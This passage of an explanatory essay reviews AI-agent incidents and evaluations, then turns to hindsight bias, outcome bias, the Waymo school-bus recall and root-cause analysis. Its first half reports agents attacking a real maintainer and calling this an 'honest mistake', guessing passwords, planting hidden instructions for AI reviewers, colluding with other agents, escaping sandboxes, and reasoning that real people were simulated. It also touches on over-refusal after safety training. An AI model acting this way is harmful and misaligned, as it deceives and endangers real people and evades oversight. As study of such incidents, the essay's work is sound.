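A member of the public suspected the code, opened it in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it, and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

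The other eight runs contained similar behaviour. In six of them, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password, and in five it tried to plant hidden instructions for any AI system that might review its code. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not fully independent, so a margin of error that assumes they were will be too narrow.

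### AISI's first explanations and changes

In its first account, AISI blamed both the agent and the test. The agent was persistent, the task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the internet for attacks. It had not thought this necessary for models that had been through alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend.

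AISI responded by building finer controls on what its test machines can reach, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run. It also added checks that each task has a permitted solution. By October it had stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These changes should help regardless of why the agent misbehaved. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their containment, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. Nobody was monitoring any of these tests as they ran. A lesson about monitoring therefore applies to all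 four organisations, whereas the reason Mythos 5 attacked in one run might not hold even for its next.

### Sixteen edits to one episode

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers investigated the model's reasons. They summarised the transcript, as the agent's software does when a transcript grows too long, up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code.

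The original summary called the people Mythos 5 had found "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The researchers replaced such wording with neutral terms, then added up to 16 clarifications. These included that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that Mythos 5 had found it through a coincidence of keywords, and that there could be consequences for real people. The model then continued for up to 50 turns while another AI system imitated the tools' replies, so nothing reached the internet.

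With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every continuation, including all 25 that the researchers ran with the full set of 16 clarifications. Those 25 results suggest a true attack rate above about 86% with the full set. The researchers counted preparing an attack as attacking.

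They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which stated that the maintainers were real and out of scope and told the model to undo anything it had done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 continuations. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Still, the prohibition worked far better than the 16 clarifications. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 had also responded to a prohibition but not to signs that its target was real.

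Järviniemi and colleagues added the clarifications in random combinations and reported the results by how many were added. Their experiment therefore measures how much evidence Mythos 5 needed, but not which facts it responded to. Changing one clarification at a time would take only 16 versions, but it could miss facts that matter only in combination. Testing every combination would catch those facts but take 65,536 versions.

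The researchers also examined why Mythos 5 so often concluded that the maintainer was simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, and Mythos 5 commonly took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the organisers, although many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 also argued that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because an exercise would never require attacking a stranger. This argument assumes that the attack was the intended solution.

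The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave that answer more often as its attack went on. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the tool outputs from 25 of these continuations and judged that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real in 18 and simulated in only one.

Anthropic had found the same pattern in the incident with the malicious Python package, where Mythos 5 became less willing to acknowledge possible harm as the run went on. Two teams have therefore found biased reasoning in separate attacks by this model, which is better evidence of a general weakness than more replays of either transcript.

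### Why one notice worked and sixteen edits failed

In Anthropic's replays of the package incident, a single line saying that a host was live on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. Nobody has isolated the reason for the difference, but the experiments varied in several ways that could explain it.

Anthropic put its line in a tool's output just before the model chose what to do. AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary, and the model then took up to 50 turns. In Anthropic's own tests, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect within three turns.

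The attack on the maintainer was also further along. Anthropic inserted its evidence before Mythos 5 had committed to uploading the package, whereas by the time of AISI's summary, the model already had a working GitHub account and had posted a message asking the maintainer to run a malicious script. The edited summary still listed the malicious pull request among the next steps, so Mythos 5 read its own plan alongside reasons to abandon it.

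The teams also counted attacks differently. Anthropic counted only uploads of the package by the original route, so continuations in which the model looked for a simulated way instead did not count. AISI counted any further move against the maintainer, over a much longer continuation. Some of the searches in Anthropic's replays might have become attacks if the replays had lasted longer.

A fair comparison would test the same sentence in both transcripts, once in the latest tool output and once in a summary. If it worked only in the tool output, operators would know to put warnings next to risky actions. If, in both positions, it worked in the package incident but failed against the maintainer, the stage of the attack would be a more likely explanation than the sentence's position.

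Until someone runs that test, operators shouldn't assume that a clear statement of scope will stop an agent. Anthropic's replays suggested it might, but XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of the 10 runs where AISI's faulty prompt had put it off limits. Obeying would have meant giving up the intended solution, so these runs tested obedience harder than most tasks do.

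### One hundred other scenarios

To find out how common such attacks were, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises. Each had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model sets up a situation and simulates everything the tested model encounters. They recorded how far each model went, from looking into an outside party to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

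| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
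| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models tried to deliver malicious code at least once, so the attack on the maintainer was not a fluke or a fault of just one model. But the rates vary too widely to predict another model's behaviour from Mythos 5's.

The last column matters most for the two models that never attacked. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it considered an attack out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5 was stopped mostly by practical difficulties, such as creating an account, and might attack if it were more capable or the obstacles were lower. Its successors attacked more often. The researchers think Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached its context limit before the test ended.

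Even with no attacks in 300 runs, the true rate could be about 1%. The runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than runs of 300 different scenarios would be.

The 60% rate for Mythos 5 is much higher than its 21% rate of unsanctioned actions in the original exercise, probably in part because every simulated run began after the permitted methods had failed, the point at which the attack on the maintainer began. The 60% therefore estimates the risk for an agent that is already stuck.

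Anthropic's pre-release tests had given little warning of the gap between these models. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of most earlier Claude models. The company later acknowledged that it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of a real and a simulated environment and had no permitted solution. Evaluators learned from the incidents to examine this kind of situation, which a broad set of tests had failed to identify.

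### Anthropic's simulated replications

Anthropic built its own scenarios for the September assessment of its incidents. In one set, the model could solve a security exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. A run counted as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a malicious file, deceived someone or broke into an outside system. In another set, agents doing software engineering, data work or system maintenance couldn't finish their tasks without probing or escaping the *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain them.

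| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The second column shows that agents overstep their limits outside security work too, which matters for the database operators because their agent does routine system maintenance. But the two tests rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 had the third-highest rate of severe harm in the security exercise but never tried to leave the sandbox. Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave, although its chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher.

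Anthropic's figures also differ greatly from AISI's. Opus 5 caused severe harm in 31% of Anthropic's runs, but tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of AISI's. Anthropic's measure was broader, because creating a fake identity was enough to count as severe harm. The AI system running Anthropic's scenarios also tried to provoke bad behaviour. Both teams' finding that Mythos 5 was by far the worst model in security exercises is more reliable than either team's percentages.

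In every severely harmful run, the model treated something about its situation as fake. Mythos 5 dismissed the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. The environment was simulated, so the behaviour of a model that noticed this is weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

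### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Anthropic also tested whether its models would repeat an attack by OpenAI's agents. During an evaluation, those agents had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026.

Anthropic recreated parts of the attack in a simplified simulation and gave the agent a security task it could not complete honestly. To cheat, the agent had to break into an internal system that distributes software and use it to reach a computer with internet access. It then had to upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, steal a password-like token, and read a private dataset. The exploits were deliberately easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill. The agent could also find notes from other agents explaining how to carry out the attack.

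None of the eight Claude models in the table above attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it. After that training, this version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs.

The modified model serves a similar purpose to a positive control. If every model had scored zero, the attack might have been impossible in this scenario. Because the modified model completed it, the other models' zeros are some evidence about their willingness to attack. The result also suggests that training on flawed tasks can make such attacks more likely, though it doesn't establish why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did. The instructions warned that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability would not count as a solution, which may have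 discouraged models that would otherwise have attacked.

### Old transcripts and newer models

Anthropic also gave transcripts of its own incidents to other models and let each choose the next step. The table shows roughly how often a model declined to proceed with the harmful action.

| Point in the transcript | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 is about to commit to the malicious package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
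| The internal research model is about to engage its target's neighbours | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 has just found the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |

A single incident is a poor basis for choosing between models, even when it is replayed many times. Someone with only the first transcript would conclude that Opus 5 had solved the problem, while someone with only the second would conclude that it was no better than the model that caused the incident. At that second point, the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 declined about 85% of the time, more often than either newer model.

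The way the transcripts were selected also favours the newer models in such comparisons. Anthropic has these transcripts because the original models behaved badly at these points. If each model has its own weak spots, a test made from one model's failures will tend to make that model look worse than the rest. The remedy is to test every model on the others' failures too, including incidents the newer models cause.

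The newer models were also continuing actions that they had not chosen. Macar and colleagues found that reasoning inserted from other transcripts had much less effect than reasoning the model had produced itself, so a newer model may abandon another model's plan more readily than its own. Anthropic warns that a single turn continuing a transcript the model did not produce does not reliably show how the model would behave from the start.

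Anthropic ran a longer replay from the moment when the internal research model recognised a real company and stopped its attack. Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14% of continuations, the internal model in 5.5%, and Opus 5 in none, so all three usually continued the attack.

### Better training or recognising the test

In most of these tests, Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 behaved better than it did. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

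*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort results in either direction. A model may attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and expects no one to get hurt, in which case the test will exaggerate the danger. The test will understate it if the model holds back because it suspects that someone is checking whether it respects limits.

Järviniemi and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning for suspicions that the tools' replies were fabricated or that the run was an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the replies were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may not reflect how it would behave on the real internet. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models mentioned one much more often, and after reading transcripts, the researchers think this suspicion may partly explain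 why Opus 5.5 did not attack.

Models may also suspect they are being tested without writing it down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* relays Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, an earlier model privately considered whether it was being tested. This was most common in the scenarios most important for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown.

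Evaluation awareness alone could explain the drop in attacks from 60% to 1% only if Opus 5 suspected a test in most runs. Suppose it had the same tendency to attack as Mythos 5, but never attacked when it suspected an alignment test. If its suspicions arose at random, it would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs. If they arose only in runs where it would otherwise have attacked, 59% would be enough. If it suspected a test in fewer than 59% of runs, including runs where it didn't write the suspicion down, it must have improved in some other way too.

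Anthropic's best evidence that training reduces biased reasoning comes from a branch of Mythos 5 that showed less of it after extra practice at accepting failure. The branch and the version without the extra practice came from the same partly trained model, which removes many of the differences found between separate products. But the practice might also have taught the branch to recognise tests that set an impossible task. If Anthropic measured how often each version suspected it was being tested and found similar rates, its explanation would be much stronger.

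Researchers could also keep the model the same and make the test more realistic. If attacks increased as the model's suspicion fell, its earlier good behaviour would have depended at least partly on recognising the test. Comparing only the runs in which the model wrote nothing about a test would be easier but less convincing, because it might have suspected one without writing so. The scenarios that arouse no suspicion may also be the ones that give it the least reason to attack.

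The most direct evidence would come from testing the agent during real work. Operators of the migration agent could place decoy databases among its ordinary jobs, with the same kinds of names and credentials as live ones but no data that anyone needs. If the agent deleted tables from the decoys as rarely as it did in the laboratory, the operators would have good reason to believe their repair had worked.

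A model may still think it is in a simulation when it is doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model indicated it thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that nothing around it is real, because it may write the same thing while working on a live system.

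## How a single episode misleads those who learn from it

Reviewers read the migration agent's log knowing that it ends with a deleted table, which the agent did not know when it acted. This hindsight distorts how they read the log, and a vivid failure can also push them into a repair that is far too broad or far too narrow.

### Knowing how it ended

An accident looks more predictable afterwards than it did before. Baruch Fischhoff measured this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Participants read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of them were given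 a false one.

| Outcome of the war | Estimate without an ending | Estimate by the group given this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The last column adds up to about 170%, although all four groups read the same description of the war. Across all the events Fischhoff used, telling people the outcome raised the estimate of its probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The less likely an outcome had seemed, the more its odds rose, so people investigating a rare disaster may be especially prone to this error.

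The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. Participants who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1. An investigator with the same bias will pick out the log entries that fit the accident and neglect the rest.

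Trying to ignore the ending hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked new participants to answer as they would have without knowing it, the average rise was still 9.2 points. This experiment is stronger evidence that knowing the ending misleads people, because someone who learns how a war ended may reasonably revise their estimate, but that knowledge shouldn't change their judgment of what they would have thought beforehand.

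FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. In 2021, Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment on ignoring the ending, using 890 people. One of the failures is a preregistered study from 2025. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than 24 out of 24 suggests.

One remedy is to look for the supposed warning sign in runs that ended well. Suppose the live database and the test copy had similar names in 200 of the operators' 500 runs, and that one of those runs ended in the deletion while the other 199 were uneventful migrations. It would then be unfair to say that the deletion was obvious beforehand, though stopping whenever the names are similar might still be worthwhile.

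Operators can also hide the ending from reviewers. They can cut the transcript just before the deletion, mix it with transcripts from ordinary runs cut at similar points, and ask which ones look dangerous. Language models are convenient reviewers because a fresh copy of a model has no memory of the incident, unlike colleagues who spent the afternoon restoring the table.

### Judging a decision by its result

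Even people who know the exact odds judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, called this *outcome bias*. Unlike hindsight bias, it can occur without any change in how likely the outcome seems.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but their ratings were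 still higher when the outcome was good.

A later experiment used gambles, so that participants could not suspect the decision-maker of missing a clue. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated the choice to take the $200 lower if they learned that the gamble would have won. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

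Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be relevant when judging a decision. If a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Results also help people learn unknown odds, as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck does. The first reason for considering outcomes is weaker for a language-model agent, because a complete transcript contains everything the agent had observed.

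The migration agent skipped the check in all 500 runs. If the other circumstances were the same, skipping it was no worse a choice in the run that deleted a table than in the 499 harmless ones. With the rates assumed earlier, and counting only permanent losses, it was a bad choice if the operators would give up more than about 88 hours of work to avoid one such loss.

Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness when it has little data, because it scores actions by the rewards that follow them. Luck tends to average out over thousands of episodes, but when an agent trains on only one, luck will affect what it learns as much as its choices do.

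### The hot stove effect

A bad experience can also keep a learner from gathering the evidence that would correct the lesson it drew. Mark Twain observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot one again, but won't jump on a cold one either. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency to rely on small samples* traces the name of the *hot stove effect* to this remark. Denrell and March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even if they don't dislike risk.

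Suppose option A always earns 1 point, while option B usually earns 2 but occasionally loses 10. After its first loss from B, the learner never chooses B again.

| | B loses 1 time in 20 | B loses 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average earned by B | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Better option | B | A |
| Chance that the learner has dropped B within 50 trials | 92% | 99% |
| Average cost of choosing the worse option | 0.4 per trial | 0.2 per trial |

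If B causes a loss once in 20 trials, it is the better option, but the learner almost always abandons it and never finds this out, because choosing A provides no information about B. If losses come once in 10 trials, dropping B is right. The learner can't tell from the first loss which rate is the true one. A first loss on the 14th trial, for example, is almost equally likely under either rate.

About 200 trials of B would be enough, roughly nine times in ten, to tell whether B is better or worse. The learner would lose about 40 points on average during the test if B was worse, but would gain about 80 if B was better and go on gaining afterwards.

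Using an option less, without dropping it, produces a milder form of the same bias. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, imagines learners who try something twice, then ten more times if the first results averaged above zero but only once more if they averaged below. The true average is zero. A learner who starts with an average of 1 can expect to finish at about 0.17, because ten new results dilute the lucky start, while one who starts at −1 can expect to finish at −0.67. If individual results have a standard deviation of 1, the learners' final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of learners finish below zero. A company that responds to one deletion by using its agent only occasionally is in the same position as a learner whose first results were bad.

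Careful reasoning removes only part of the problem. Denrell proves that learners who apply Bayes' rule correctly make estimates that are right on average, but under common assumptions most of them still end up too pessimistic. The estimates average out because a few learners are much too optimistic while many are slightly too pessimistic.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also keeps the learner longer with options that really are bad. A shield that permanently blocks an action after one catastrophe is the opposite extreme from slow learning. If the outcome depended partly on chance, the shield may block a useful action.

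That can still be the right policy. The calculation for option B assumes that the learner survives the loss and can earn the points back. If the loss would destroy the learner, the 92% in the table becomes the chance of destruction within 50 trials, and B's higher average doesn't make up for that risk. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, describes an evolutionary explanation of why people may learn to avoid such dangers after a single experience: a small band of hunter-gatherers that lost many members at once might have become too small to survive.

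The operators therefore have to decide which kind of loss they face. They can tolerate many deletions that the backup repairs, but permanently losing a customer's only records might close the company. They can also avoid much of the dilemma by letting the agent migrate copies of databases, where a deletion does no harm. If the copies are realistic, this gives the operators the information they would miss if the agent avoided migrations.

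### When avoiding one danger creates another

When people avoid one danger, what they do instead may be more dangerous. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a while. Gigerenzer notes that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight, such as one from Boston to Los Angeles.

In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gigerenzer estimated that in the three months after the attacks, more people died because they drove to avoid flying than there were passengers killed on the four planes. His 2006 paper extended the estimate to a year. He averaged the fatal crashes in each calendar month over the previous five years, added nine a month for a slight rise already visible in 2001, and compared the result with the actual count. There were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected, which he converted into 1,595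 deaths, about six times the 256 people killed aboard the planes.

The timing fits his explanation. Traffic on rural interstate highways, which carry many long journeys, had been growing by about 1% a year but rose by 5.2% in the last three months of 2001. Both the extra driving and the extra deaths faded after about 12 months.

The number of deaths is much less certain. Gigerenzer first estimated 353 for the last three months of 2001, and later analyses with other baselines estimated about 1,000. Another comparison covered only the last 20 days of September and found no clear rise from the year before. In a reply subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, Kuss questioned whether national totals can support a claim about individuals, since they don't show whether the people who died would otherwise have flown. New security checks also made flying less convenient, and deaths per mile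 rose, so fear of flying may not explain all of the increase.

Avoidance doesn't always have this effect. After bombs killed about 200 people on commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took the train less often, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found no corresponding rise in road deaths. Gigerenzer reports that highway traffic fell, and suggests that Spain's weaker car culture and better public transport may help explain the difference.

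The operators also need to ask how often whatever replaces the agent fails. Suppose the agent deleted a live table about once in 500 migrations, and 100 of every 500 migrations require deleting an old table. After the accident, the company gives those 100 jobs to its staff. If the staff delete the wrong table more than once in 100 jobs, the change causes more accidents than it prevents.

Safety training can overcorrect a language model too. In 2023 Federico Bianchi and colleagues added examples of safe answers to the training data of small Llama models. A few hundred examples made the models much safer, but too many made them refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. Paul Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest from requests like these, such as how to "kill" a computer program that has stopped responding. These models are old, so they are a poor guide to how often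 current ones refuse harmless requests.

Developers can avoid overcorrection if they measure it, as Peng and colleagues did by testing their jailbreak filter on harmless requests. For the migration agent, every practice task in which deleting a table is wrong should be paired with a similar task in which deleting it is right. Otherwise the agent can score perfectly by never deleting anything.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

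A repair can also be too narrow. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed one of Waymo's driverless cars driving around a stopped school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on.

The company had updated every affected car by November 17 and filed a formal recall in December. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) puts the number of cars at 3,067. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered the fixes sufficient, believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, and declined a request from Texas officials to suspend service around schools.

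The school district in Austin, Texas, had been using cameras on its buses to count violations. In a letter that NHTSA placed in its file, the district listed 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after November 5, when Waymo assured the district in a letter that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. Some of those five might have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

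That explanation doesn't account for the later violations. In December, Waymo tested its software with the district's own buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports 24 violations by the middle of January, including one on January 12, eight weeks after Waymo had finished the update. The NTSB lists another incident on January 14, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and is investigating the cause.

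On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a *recall query*, which examines whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA stated in its filing that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, but the public can't see the total. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. A citation requires someone to report the car and the police to act, so a lack of citations doesn't show that there were no violations.

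A majority of incidents after the update proves that the update did not end the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. Suppose the incidents cover three school months before the update and eight after it, with the same amount of driving each month. If the update halved the incident rate, 4 of every 7 incidents would still happen after it. To measure the update's effect, NHTSA needs to know how often Waymo's cars met stopped school buses before and after it.

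Nobody has established why the violations continued. The update may not have fully corrected the fault Waymo identified, or a second fault may have produced the same behaviour. The recall covered only software released from August 20, 2025, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Education Week (2026) reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of the nine happened before August 20, the recalled software can't have caused it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the probe will look for the causes as well as assess the remedy.

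Waymo and its regulator learned that the repair was incomplete because the district had kept counting illegal passes. Cameras on buses recorded every kind of illegal passing, whatever software fault caused it. After adding the check, the database operators should likewise keep counting all deletions of live tables, not only the cases of wrong credentials that the check was designed to catch. If the old rate was 1 in 500, they would need about 1,500 runs without a deletion to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all.

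### Why investigators distrust a single root cause

Many organisations investigate an accident by asking why it happened, then why that happened, until they reach a *root cause* to remove. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that the stopping point is largely arbitrary. Investigators tend to stop at a familiar cause, at one they know how to fix, or where the records run out.

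A security engineer, a database administrator and a model developer could each settle on a different cause of the deletion, and all be right. The cause chosen determines who has to change, so people may push for one that requires someone else to change.

Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control. The investigator starts from the rule the system should have enforced, here that no migration may delete a live table, and asks which parts of the system were supposed to enforce it and why each was inadequate. This produces a set of weaknesses to repair instead of one culprit.

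Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006) that investigators construct causes rather than find them. He asks why an action made sense to the person at the time, given what they could see and were trying to do. For a language-model agent, investigators can test an answer by replaying the episode.

Hindsight makes a single chain of causes look more convincing than it should. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper in 2003 contrasts two approaches to medical errors. One is to reconstruct the past to find and remove the causes of each error. The other is to use past cases to work out what makes the job dangerous and to make those dangers visible to the people doing it. The commentary favors the second approach but notes that hindsight can mislead people who use it too, since a danger that seems glaring after an accident may not have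 been noticeable before.

A known fault should still be fixed promptly. After the first 737 MAX crash, the flight-control software needed fixing regardless of what else was wrong at Boeing or the FAA. A broad investigation can also keep finding contributing conditions indefinitely, and a report with forty recommendations may lead to fewer repairs than a report with two. But the investigation should continue after the immediate fault is fixed.

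### Whether organisations learn from disasters

Studies of three dangerous industries found that organisations do learn from disasters, despite the many ways that learning can go wrong.

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure and on their previous experience. A failed launch forces an organisation to question its methods, which it has little reason to do after a success. In October 2002, for example, foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank and hit a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam fatally damaged Columbia during its launch.

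In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan studied accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines between 1983 and 1997. Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had varied causes later had lower accident rates than those whose accidents and incidents had similar causes. Their explanation is that varied causes prompt a deeper search, whereas similar accidents invite a simple answer such as blaming the pilot. This benefit was mostly limited to specialist airlines. Generalist airlines improved through other companies' experience and better technology.

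These findings support the critics of root causes, but they are discouraging for anyone with only one accident to learn from, because a single accident can't provide variety. The nearest substitute is to learn from other organisations' accidents as well. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) found some support for this in American coal mining. Mines became better at preventing disasters after their own disasters and after disasters at other mines.

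An organisation can appear to become safer after a disaster even if it has changed nothing. Of the 1,000 companies described earlier, whose agents each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of deleting a table on any run, about five will lose a table in their first 500 runs. Even if those companies change nothing, each has a 99.5% chance of getting through the next 500 runs without a deletion, and its managers will probably believe they have learned their lesson. The three industry studies are less vulnerable to this mistake because they related accident rates to experience across many organisations and years. But their results are therefore averages, which can't be used to tell how much safer one organisation should expect to become after one disaster.

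The airline and mining industries also had advantages that most operators of AI agents lack. Official investigators examine serious accidents and publish what they find, so competitors can learn the details without having the accident themselves. When a company's migration agent deletes a table, other companies can learn from it only if that company publishes more than the fact that it happened.
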